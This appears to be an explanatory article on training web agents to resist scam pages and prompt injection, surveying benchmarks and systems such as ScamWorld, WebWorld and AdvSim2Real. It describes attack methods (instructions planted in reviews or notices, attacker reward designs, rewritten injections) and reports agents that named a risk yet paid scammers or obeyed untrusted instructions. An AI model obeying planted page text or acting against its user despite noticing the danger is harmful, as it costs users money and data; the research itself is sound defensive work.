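# Training web agents against scam pages written by an adversary model

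## What is a scam page to a web agent, and how often does it work?

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. Software called a scaffold runs the browser, passing the model a description of the current page and carrying out the action the model returns. Strangers write most of the pages an agent reads, and a hostile page can lead the agent to act against its user. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which a second model writes hostile pages and earns a reward whenever the agent fails on them.

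### What the agent sees and what it can do

A user might ask an agent to buy a named pair of headphones for at most $150, using a saved card. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the designs of popular agents and found that they share a cycle of observing, planning and acting. The scaffold first collects the page in one or more forms, such as a screenshot, the HTML (the code that holds the page's text and structure) or the accessibility tree (a condensed outline that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids). It then adds this material and the user's request to a prompt, and the model outputs the next action, such as clicking, scrolling, typing text or opening a new address. The page changes, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete.

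To buy the headphones, the agent types the name into a search box, opens a product page, adds the item to the cart, fills in a delivery address and confirms the payment. The user can undo most of these steps, but it is much harder to reverse the payment or take back an address, card number or password that the agent has typed into a form. The agent's choice of shop comes earlier and is easier to overlook, but it determines who receives the money and the data.

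The format in which an agent receives the page may also matter. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received only screenshots with agents that also received the page's HTML elements and a screenshot with boxes drawn around the buttons. The agents with the extra input avoided 93% to 100% of pop-up advertisements, against 66% for the screenshot-only agents, apparently because the box revealed a faint close button. The screenshot-only agents tended to do better on advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, where the box sometimes enclosed the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. None of these differences between individual agents was statistically significant, so they only hint at a mechanism.

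Some shopping assistants can already spend money. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams* that ChatGPT lets customers buy within the chat and that Amazon's assistant can buy a product automatically once its price drops below a set level, though people still use these tools far more for recommendations than for purchases.

### Three hostile versions of the headphones page

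Suppose the shop is honest, but an outsider has posted a product review that tells the agent to send the user's address somewhere else. This is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it depart from the user's request. The attack succeeds only if the agent treats a stranger's text as though the user had written it, and the harmful act has nothing to do with the user's request to buy headphones.

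A real shop that sells the right headphones may still put a paid warranty in the cart without being asked. Ersoy and colleagues built a test shop that does this. The trick is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers visitors into choices against their interest. An agent could catch it by comparing the cart with the user's request. Dark patterns are common, and Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its foreign counterparts that found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined. By contrast, they describe injection attacks on agents as little documented outside the laboratory.

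A scam page is a page whose false claims or design lead the agent to an act that harms its user. A fake store, for example, copies a known brand's logo and photographs, lists headphones at a believable discount and takes payment for goods that its owners will never send. The page contains no orders for the agent and adds nothing extra to the cart. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *ScamWorld* that an agent on such a site can do harm without ever leaving the user's task. A rule against treating page text as the user's instructions would stop an order planted in a review, but it doesn't help here, because the agent is following the user's own request and has to judge whether the shop's claims are true.

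Fake stores have become cheap to make. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that the data company Spokeo had found 65 stores imitating 60 brands by mid-November 2026. It also reports that Podqi, a firm that monitors for intellectual property infringement, asked popular AI tools where to buy particular brands and found that more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. That category includes more than fraud, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would lose its user's money.

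These kinds of page overlap somewhat. Wu and colleagues, for example, count sites with hidden subscription charges as scams, but other researchers would classify hidden charges as a dark pattern.

### The basic terms of training

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the agent attempt many tasks. Each attempt, from the first page to the last action, is called a rollout. A program or another model gives each rollout a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make actions that earned high rewards more likely and actions that earned low rewards less likely.

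The score doesn't indicate why a rollout went well, so its definition matters. If the agent earns full reward for reaching an order confirmation, buying an unwanted warranty doesn't lower its reward, and paying a fake store counts as a success. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that training should reward agents for avoiding manipulation and keeping to the user's intention, as well as for finishing tasks. *Don't Click That* (2026) is one attempt to teach agents to resist manipulation.

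In adversarial training, the attacker is the model that writes or alters pages to make the agent fail, and the defender is the web agent that learns to resist it. The attack success rate is the share of attacked rollouts in which the agent does what the attack was designed to make it do. If 30 of 100 attacked rollouts of the headphones purchase end in a payment to the fake store, the rate is 30%. Clean completion is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Neither number means much alone, since an agent that refuses every purchase has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no shopping tasks.

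### How often scam sites deceive current agents

Scam sites vanish quickly, and an agent tested on a live one could send real money to criminals, so Wu and colleagues rebuilt reported scam sites on their own machines. They started with 88,009 web addresses reported as scams, recovered 9,152 complete pages from the live web and archives, and ended with 363 working sites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment platforms, rental listings and job offers. Six models from six companies then attempted 377 ordinary user tasks on these sites, once each, with at most 60 actions per attempt. The team counted an agent as deceived if it took the final harmful action, such as confirming a payment or submitting a password, regardless of what it told the user afterwards.

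GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest deception rate, at 11%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash followed at 18%, Kimi K3 at 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 35%. On 53 legitimate sites built in the same way, the models completed between 94% and 100% of tasks, so they were not avoiding fraud by refusing to buy. But Luna warned the user in 79% of attempts, the same rate as Haiku. Most of the gap between their deception rates comes from attempts in which Luna neither paid nor warned the user, usually because of its own limitations.

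The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams designed to obtain a payment, but only 2% of those designed to obtain credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled no model, while the hardest fifth accounted for 67% of the failures. Those hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services requiring an ordinary payment, as in the example of the agent buying headphones.

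A fake store on the real web could succeed more often than these rates suggest. Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final action, which is reasonable because an agent can't detect fraud without any evidence of it. They had to add that sign themselves on about half of the sites, and a shop that never ships its goods may not show a comparable one. However, every attempt began with the agent already on the scam site, so the results measure the risk per encounter but don't show how often an agent would reach such a site.

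### Why the rates for dark patterns differ so much

Tests of dark patterns have produced a much wider range of results. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 from saved copies of real ones. Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to insert 123 tricks into 55 live consumer sites, and Ersoy and colleagues built four websites on which they could switch individual tricks on and off. The tests differ in what they count as a failure, as the table shows.

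| Test | Tasks | What counts as failure | Failure rate of agents | Failure rate of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamWorld (Wu and colleagues) | 377, on rebuilt scam sites | The agent takes the final harmful action, even if it voices concern | 11–35% | Not tested |
| DECEPTICON (Cuvin and colleagues) | 600 generated, 100 from real sites | The trick takes effect, even if the agent also completes the task | 60–79% generated, 55–71% real | 31% generated, 33% real |
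| SusBench (Guo and colleagues) | 313, on live sites | The agent takes the promoted option, keeps a preselected extra or never opens hidden fee information | 32–38% | 33% |
| TrickyArena (Ersoy and colleagues) | 88 pairings of a task with one trick | The agent's logged actions meet the trick's goal | 12–72% | Not tested |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 68% to 76% of the generated tasks in DECEPTICON but on only 32% to 38% of the tasks in SusBench, while people failed at nearly the same rate in both. The table therefore should not be read as a ranking of threats. The way Cuvin and colleagues made DECEPTICON's generated pages may explain part of the gap. They had an agent attempt each task and used the result as a signal for making the trick harder. They ran only one round of this, to avoid fitting the pages to one agent's behaviour. Hardening cannot explain the whole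 gap, because agents did almost as badly on DECEPTICON's copies of real sites, which had not gone through that process.

The tricks also differ between SusBench and DECEPTICON, even when they share a name. Agents avoided fake social proof, meaning invented signs of popularity, about 93% of the time in SusBench, but it worked on 60% to 94% of attempts in DECEPTICON. In the SusBench example, a false popularity claim accompanies a trial offer that the agent can decline with one click. In DECEPTICON, such claims can bias the agent's choice between products, where there is no single button to refuse. Concealment worked better in SusBench. Agents and people together avoided hidden information only 11% of the time and preselected extras, such as the unwanted warranty, only 29%. Guo and colleagues detected no overall difference between the five agents and the human participants, but the comparison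 included only 29 people, who were young and well educated.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern and found a similar division. All six avoided tricks based on urgency, shaming and social proof, but most failed against harmful defaults and hidden information. Because the study used one task per type, it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do. Two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, sometimes stopped to ask the user before a sensitive step, which the four models running in a general-purpose scaffold never did.

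### Whether more capable models do better

Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to manipulate. Across four sizes of the Qwen-2.5-VL model, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the rate at which tricks worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 16,384 increased the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. For OpenAI's o3, extra reasoning made no clear difference.

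But an agent that gets stuck before the checkout can't fall for a trick there. With the short reasoning limit, Gemini completed only 16.4% of the tasks, and at least 46% of its attempts ended with neither the task done nor the trick triggered, so much of its apparent resistance was ordinary failure. Ersoy and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran six agents on one underlying model, GPT-4o. BrowserUse completed 76% of tasks on clean pages and fell for 69% of the tricks, while WebArena completed 31% and fell for 15%. Recordings showed weak agents stalling or failing before they reached the trick. Competence doesn't fully determine the rate, though, since DoBrowser completed nearly as many clean tasks as BrowserUse (73%) but fell for only 46% of the tricks.

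Some of the effect of longer reasoning may still be real. In one DECEPTICON task, Gemini closed a sales pop-up, but with the longer limit it later recalled the pop-up as possible evidence of quality and bought the promoted product. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which covers six models from three providers, likewise concludes that more reasoning alone is unlikely to help agents disregard persuasive cues and can make some cues more effective.

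All six models in ScamWorld completed nearly every legitimate task, yet their deception rates differed threefold, so incompetence probably explains little of the difference. ScamWorld tested only one model from each company, and several came from the company's faster and cheaper line, so the results don't show whether a larger model from the same company would have been deceived less often.

### Agents that name the risk and pay anyway

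In 220 of the 492 ScamWorld attempts that ended in deception, the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final action. One agent booking a rental questioned a private owner's deposit, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern but continued mostly cited the user's request as their reason, and sometimes treated a spending limit as consent to unexpected fees. Tang and colleagues report a milder version, in which agents noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked but left it ticked.

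When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. This suggests that many failures come from not checking, rather than from being unable to recognise a scam. However, asking the question prompts suspicion, so the agents may not have recognised the fraud while shopping.

A further experiment supports that reading. The team added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and advising the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models tested, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and on payment tasks it fell from 34% to 2%. Completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Because the warning is so easy to add, any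 training method aimed at scam pages should be compared with it.

Warnings have been less effective against dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of the tricks, along with instructions to avoid them, but this reduced the tricks' effectiveness by only 12% on average. Using a separate model to point out the suspect element on each page reduced it by 28.6%. One plausible reason for the weaker effect of warnings is that an agent can avoid a fraud by stopping, whereas an agent buying headphones must find out how to remove an unwanted warranty from its cart and still complete the purchase.

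## How does a round of training against generated pages run?

Adversarial training updates a model on inputs that make it fail, whereas a warning in the prompt leaves the model unchanged. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

### From altered images to generated attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a way to alter a picture, with little computation, so that a classifier mislabels it but a person hardly notices the change. The method works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. The team then trained a network of the same kind with equal weight on ordinary and altered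 images, and its error on altered images fell to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

The team kept making new altered images during training, so the attack always targeted the current version of the network. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the altered ones. The benefit therefore came from targeting the network's weaknesses, which is the reason to use an attacker.

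Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of such training as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for an alteration to the image. S is the set of alterations the attacker may make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that gives the highest loss for each image. The outer "min" is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of those losses over all images as small as possible. In practice a developer alternates between the two, attacking a batch of images, updating the classifier and attacking again.

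If the loss is small even for the worst permitted alteration, no permitted alteration can fool the classifier. That guarantee depends on how close the search comes to the worst case, and it covers only alterations in S. For small changes to pixels, Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that their search came close. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, it always reached a similar loss. Even so, under the strongest attacks, their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46% of images correctly, compared with more than 89% for their digit network.

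With language models, an attacker can write an entirely new input instead of altering an existing one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red-teaming, the practice of searching for a system's failures before outsiders find them. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. With prompting alone, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept repeating one pattern that worked. This narrowing, called mode collapse, appeared under the weakest penalty they tried for drifting from the attacker's original style of writing. A defender trained on such questions might learn little beyond how to answer that one pattern. Perez and colleagues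 suggested training attacker and target together but didn't do it themselves.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains an attacker model and a target model in turns. In each round, the attacker writes prompts that resemble its earlier successes, the target answers them, and two scoring models rate each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target trains on its own answers that scored well on both. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%. The helpfulness score prevents the target from learning to refuse everything. In one example from the paper, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it stayed out of the training data. A web agent needs a similar check against refusing every purchase.

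### What changes when the altered input is a web page

The min-max objective can also describe a web agent. The input x becomes a task and its pages, δ is whatever the attacker adds to them, and the loss is the failure of the task. But each part is harder to compute than it was for images.

For an image, the developer can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. A web agent takes a series of actions on a changing site, and often the only result is success or failure at the end. The developer can't directly calculate how the words on the page affected that result, so the attacker has to learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, and each trial requires a complete rollout. The attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the pages it could write. The developer therefore has no comparable evidence that it has found anything close to the worst case, and the guarantee for image classifiers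 doesn't apply.

The set of permitted changes is also difficult to define. A faintly altered picture of a 7 still shows a 7, but a change to a web page can alter what the agent should do. An instruction planted in a review normally doesn't change the right outcome, so the agent should still buy the headphones. If the attacker replaces the shop with a fake one, the agent should no longer buy there, and the test for success has to change too. Some changes, such as removing the checkout button, make the task impossible, and agents learn nothing from failing it.

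Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) addressed this last problem in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, an early study of web pages generated by a learning adversary. The pages were difficult rather than deceptive. The adversary assembled sites from 40 ready-made components, such as forms, menus and shopping carts, and the agents had to find and fill in the right elements. Rewarding the adversary for every failure would encourage it to build sites that no agent could complete, so Gur and colleagues rewarded it for regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best score possible on that site.

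Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly generated site, so the team ran two agents on it and used the better score as an estimate. Regret was the better score minus the average of the two. If one agent scores 1 and the other scores −1, regret is 1. If both score −1, regret is 0, and the adversary gets no reward for a site that both agents fail. Agents trained this way completed more than 80% of attempts on some kinds of site they had never seen.

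### A simulated web as the training site

Attacked rollouts also need an environment to run in. On the live web, pages load slowly, many sites block automated visitors, and an agent that is still learning might make a purchase it cannot reverse. A developer can build test sites instead, but every new kind of task needs a site that supports it. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the real website with a world model, which predicts the next web page after an action.

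WebWorld is a language model trained on 1.06 million sequences of pages and actions. Many came from programs that clicked at random through ordinary websites, and others from agents that explored sites or carried out tasks on them. At each step, WebWorld reads the user's request and all the pages and actions so far, then writes the next page as text, usually as an accessibility tree. When an agent clicks "Add to cart", WebWorld writes a page in which the cart contains the item. The page has no shop, payment system or website code behind it. A developer can therefore set a task on any subject without building a site, and can prompt WebWorld to include something an attacker wants on the page.

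Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each page WebWorld predicted with the real one and score whether it showed the correct effect of the action. WebWorld averaged 70 to 71 out of 100 across its three sizes, close to the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on the same task. Training on 8,000 rollouts simulated by WebWorld also raised the share of tasks the model Qwen3-14B completed in WebArena, a benchmark that runs on working websites, from 15.1% to 24.3%.

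Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld too often predicts that an agent's action will have its intended result. An agent in training may therefore earn a reward for a careless action that a real site would have rejected. The team also removed low-quality and unsafe sites from its sources, so WebWorld's training data probably includes few fraudulent shops. That matters little for planted instructions, which can appear on any page, but it could make simulated scams less realistic.

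### AdvSim2Real: training on tasks before attacks

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses WebWorld to train a web agent against prompt injection rather than scams. It updates the attacker and the agent in the same run, which is known as co-training. Several other systems, including ARLAS, DMAST and CoER, also do this, and GPT-Red does it on a larger scale. AdvSim2Real adds a third learning model, which keeps changing the tasks as the agent improves.

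The system uses five models. The curriculum model, which proposes tasks, the attacker and the defender all start as copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. WebWorld-14B writes the pages, and Qwen3.8-27B, the judge, uses the record of each rollout to decide whether the agent completed the user's request. Training never changes WebWorld or the judge, so every version of the agent faces the same simulator and standard.

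Training begins without any attacks. The curriculum model writes a pool of tasks, each with a goal and a starting page. The agent attempts every task several times (six times in the run whose settings the team published), and the judge's verdicts give the share of successes, p. The curriculum model's reward for a task is based on

q(p) = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The formula gives 1 when the agent succeeds in three attempts out of six, 2/3 when it succeeds in two or four, and 1/3 when it succeeds in one or five. It gives 0 when the agent succeeds in all six or none.

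Tasks that the agent solves half the time are preferred because the training method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. If all six attempts end the same way, the comparison gives the agent nothing to learn from. In the first update of the published run, this happened in 178 of 300 groups of attempts.

The curriculum model could exploit this reward by finding one suitable task and submitting it repeatedly. Hashmi and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the number of similar proposals in the batch. The penalty is based on wording, so it could miss two tasks that differ only in phrasing.

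Once the curriculum model has learned from its rewards, it writes a new pool of tasks for the agent to train on. The agent receives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Tasks it completes about half the time count most in its update, which ends the round. After three rounds, the curriculum model stops learning and the attacker joins the training.

### One injection at a chosen moment

A round of adversarial training has five steps:

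1. The curriculum model proposes tasks, and the agent attempts them without interference. The system sets aside any task that the agent solves less than half the time.
2. The agent attempts the remaining tasks again, and the system saves each of these clean runs so that it can resume them from any step.
3. The attacker reads the goal and the starting page of a task. It then proposes one instruction to plant and the step at which the instruction should appear.
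4. The system replays each clean run up to that step and asks WebWorld to include the planted notice in the next page. The agent carries on from there, and the judge decides whether it still completes the task.
5. The attacker learns from its reward. The agent then trains on a mixture of about half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks.

The mixture includes older attacks so that the agent doesn't forget how to resist them. The system keeps only the tasks and the planted instructions, and the agent attempts them again, because an old rollout would show how an earlier version of the agent behaved.

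In this set-up, WebWorld partly determines S, the set of permitted changes. It can render a notice that a page's author might plausibly post, but it tends to soften or drop an implausible request, such as one to remove the whole site. The attacker also cannot alter the starting page, the user's request or the developer's instructions to the agent.

The attacker earns its reward for what Hashmi and colleagues call a success flip, in which an injection turns a run that had succeeded into a failure:

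$$R = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_i c_i} - \text{repetition penalty}$$

For each clean run i, c is 1 if the agent succeeded without an attack, b is 1 if it failed after the injection, and v is 1 if the planted notice appeared on the page. Each is 0 otherwise. The repetition penalty works much like the one for tasks and discourages mode collapse.

Suppose the agent makes four clean runs at a task and three of them succeed. WebWorld renders the injection in every replay, and two of the three that succeeded now fail. The attacker's reward is 2/3 before the repetition penalty. The run that failed without an attack does not count in this fraction, whatever happens in its replay.

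If every failure counted and the fourth run failed again, the attacker would receive 3/4. More importantly, an injection with no effect would receive 1/4 for a mistake that the agent had already made on its own. Under the success-flip rule, a harmless injection receives nothing, barring chance differences between runs. The rule also serves part of the purpose that regret served for Gur and colleagues, since a successful clean run shows that the agent could complete the task without the injection.

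A replay repeats the earlier steps exactly, but the agent and WebWorld may behave differently afterwards for reasons unrelated to the injection. In the later tests, 5.5% of paired rollouts failed without an attack and succeeded with one, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

A more serious problem is that nothing in the system checks whether the task is still possible after the injection. In 13.4% of the test cases in which an attack turned success into failure, the agent took exactly the same actions with and without the attack, and only its closing message differed. In one such pattern, WebWorld responded to an injected warning by blocking the submission, and the agent reported the block to the user. The judge counted this as a failure, although the agent arguably did nothing wrong.

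### What the training achieved

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agents on 150 form-filling tasks not used in training. In each task, the page contains the records and rules that determine the answer, and the agent must enter the right values and press the right button. It must also leave two protected fields unchanged and never press "Save draft" or "Reset all". In one test, the page included an injected notice with an instruction to reset the form. The untrained agent reset the form and failed, while the trained agent ignored the notice and finished the task.

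During these tests the attacker could watch each page and choose when to inject, but it still had only one injection per rollout. The team used three versions of the attacker saved during training and a held-out attacker, Kimi-K3, a far more capable model that took no part in training. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed, according to the judge.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training (average) | Kimi-K3 |
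|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| Task training only | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested |
| Task training and one adversarial round | 77.33% | 53.70% | 29.67% |
| Task training and two adversarial rounds | 78.00% | 56.44% | 30.33% |
| Task training and three adversarial rounds | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |
| Three adversarial rounds only | 76.67% | 57.04% | Not tested |

An agent counts as failing whether it obeys the planted instruction or just gets stuck, so the failure rate implied by these figures is not the attack success rate. The team didn't measure how often each kind of failure happened.

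The fully trained agent improved in every column, so it did not become more robust by giving up on tasks. Under attack, it did about as well as Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model roughly twice its size, which completed 56.96% of tasks against the same attackers. One injection from Kimi-K3 still reduced the trained agent's completion rate from 81% to 31%.

Much of the improvement in task completion under attack came from ordinary task training, in which the agent never saw an injection. It raised completion by 6.3 points, and adversarial training alone raised it by 9.0. If the two effects were independent, combining them would have added about 15 points and brought completion to 63%, but it added only 9.4. One likely explanation is that both kinds of training teach the agent to finish and submit forms, which helps with or without an attacker. When the team ran the agents in a real browser, the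 share of rollouts in which the agent never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0% during task training.

Looking only at tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it helps separate resistance from general competence. Depending on the version of the attacker, an injection ruined 40% to 46% of these tasks for the untrained agent and 31% to 39% for the fully trained one. The agent therefore became more resistant, though less so than the headline figures suggest. Leaving out task training lowered the final completion rate by 4.67 points without attacks but by only 0.44 points under attack, so task training seems to contribute mostly competence. That comparison is rough because the two versions received different amounts of computation. Each row of the table also describes a single trained agent tested several times, and a second training run might have produced different results.

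The fully trained agent's completion rate against Kimi-K3 was 7.72 points higher than the untrained agent's, and 6.67 of those points were gained by the end of the first adversarial round. The next two rounds added about 1 point against Kimi-K3 but almost 4 points against the attackers from training. This could mean that the later rounds mostly taught the agent to handle those particular attackers, although the Kimi-K3 results rest on only two runs per agent and the differences are small. An unknown part of the 6.67 points may come from task training rather than adversarial training, because the team never tested the agent with task training alone against Kimi-K3. The untrained agent ran out of its 12 permitted actions in 28% of its rollouts against Kimi-K3, compared with 14% to 15% for the trained agents, and task training might account for much of that difference.

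The attackers from training were also weaker than Kimi-K3. They tried to inject something in 67% to 81% of rollouts, whereas Kimi-K3 did so in at least 95%. When they did try, WebWorld displayed the exact text they had specified as the sign of a successful injection in fewer than 0.5% of rollouts, compared with 72% to 81% for Kimi-K3. Something harmful evidently did reach the page, because agents completed far fewer tasks in the rollouts where these attackers tried to inject. In those rollouts, the untrained agent completed 41.75% of tasks and the fully trained agent completed 49.45%.

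### What carried over to a real browser

To test whether skills learned in simulation carried over to a real browser, Hashmi and colleagues turned the 150 starting pages into working web pages and ran some of the agents on them in Chromium. A program checked the submitted form, so neither WebWorld nor the judge affected the score. The untrained agent succeeded in 25.56% of attempts and the agent with task training in 44.44%, so some of what it learned in the simulator did carry over.

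But the same agent had completed 79.33% of these tasks in WebWorld, so the simulator made it look far better than it was. In 36.4% of the paired attempts, it succeeded in the simulator but failed in the browser, while the reverse happened in only 1.6%. WebWorld accepted badly formed commands that the browser rejected, and the judge sometimes approved forms with wrong sums, such as totals of 10,102 and 8,862 where the correct figure was 21,042.

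The gap was widest on tasks where the agent had to pick the cheapest offer that met every condition. Of all the tasks in the set, these are the most similar to buying headphones under a price limit. No agent completed any of them in the browser, but the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated attempts.

None of the browser runs included attacks. The team measured robustness only inside WebWorld, with a judge that read the same planted text as the agent and could also have been misled by it. The team never ran the adversarially trained agents in the browser.

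## Should the attacker stay fixed or keep learning alongside the agent?

AdvSim2Real keeps training its attacker alongside the agent and needs new attacked rollouts in every round. Preparing the attacks in advance would be simpler and require less compute.

Developers have four main options. They can write all the attacks before training starts. They can train an attacker once against a frozen copy of the agent, then train the agent on the resulting attacks. They can co-train the two models, with the agent facing only the latest attacker. Or they can co-train them and also have the agent face earlier versions of the attacker, saved in an opponent pool.

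The research on this choice covers prompt injection and harmful requests to chatbots, not scam pages. Much of it also uses agents that call functions such as "send email" or "transfer money" instead of clicking through web pages, so the results apply only indirectly to web agents.

### Attacks written before training

Training on a fixed collection of attacks usually works against those attacks, but it works less well against adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the defender's behaviour. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7%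 for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases, since the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases and picked ones where the undefended model was already vulnerable.

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand while keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the targeted tool. The rewritten versions presented the harmful step as part of the ordinary work, and the agent departed from its task only several steps later. With the rewrites, the number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on a fixed set of injections, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, a separate guard. The team hadn't tuned the rewrites to either defence, so even a modest change of style exposed the limits of what the defences had learned.

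### An attacker trained once against a frozen agent

An attacker model can supply more varied examples than a person writing templates, but only if it keeps looking for new ones. He et al. first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Qwen3-4B and added its successful injections to a fixed training set. The resulting agent resisted attacks similar to those in the set. But the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on one family of attacks it hadn't seen. The attacker had concentrated on two templates, the same kind of mode collapse that Perez et al. saw in attacks on chatbots.

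Their system, RETA, therefore rewards the attacker for unfamiliar strategies as well as for success. A language model writes a short description of how each injection makes its request look legitimate. The system compares this description with a "dictionary" of strategies that have already appeared, and a judge gives a score s from 1 to 5 for how fully the dictionary explains the new attack. The diversity reward is

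r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

An attack earns a novelty reward of 0 if the dictionary explains it completely and 1 if the dictionary doesn't explain it at all. Every 50 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary to include successful attacks that scored 1 or 2, so a new trick loses its novelty reward soon after the attacker finds it.

To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues trained fresh agents on successive batches of attacks and measured how often a held-out family of attacks succeeded against them. Over the run, that success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The final rates are close, so this is only modest evidence that the reward produces better training data.

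The attacker faces the same undefended model throughout. Once it has finished, the agent trains on the stored attacks, with separate rewards for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning about whether each action follows from the user's request. Genetic search, the most effective adaptive attack on RETA, succeeded in 57.5% of cases against the untrained agent, 50.0% against an agent trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the generated attacks and 7.5% against the full method, which adds the reasoning reward. Most of the improvement came from generating the attacks, even though the attacker never attacked the agent during training. However, the test had only 40 cases, so the last two rates represent seven successes and three.

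Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate against RETA was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B (7 of 240 attempts) and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B (9 of 240). Against Meta-SecAlign, which uses a fixed training set, the attacks succeeded 30 times on Qwen3-4B and 12 times on Llama-3.1-8B. RETA's advantage is therefore substantial on the first model and slight on the second. But on Qwen3-4B, the RETA agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks under these attacks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign.

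In some of RETA's remaining failures, the agent stated that an injected request was untrusted and carried it out anyway, much like the ScamWorld agents that named a risk and then paid. He et al. point out that their reward depends on the result of the whole rollout, not on whether each action matches the reasoning just before it.

An attacker trained against a frozen agent also cannot find weaknesses that the agent's own training creates. Liu, Jiang and colleagues make a related argument about chatbots in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. When attacker and defender are trained in turn, they argue, attackers overfit to obsolete defences while defenders lag behind new threats. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model switches between writing harmful prompts and defending against them, so both sides keep changing.

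### How co-training can go in circles

Suppose an attacker and a defender play rock-paper-scissors, and each learns the best reply to the other's latest choice. The attacker plays rock, so the defender learns paper. The attacker switches to scissors, so the defender learns rock. The attacker then switches to paper, the defender learns scissors, and the attacker goes back to rock. The defender beat the latest attack after every update, so a chart of those results would show no problem, but it now loses to the rock it beat at the start.

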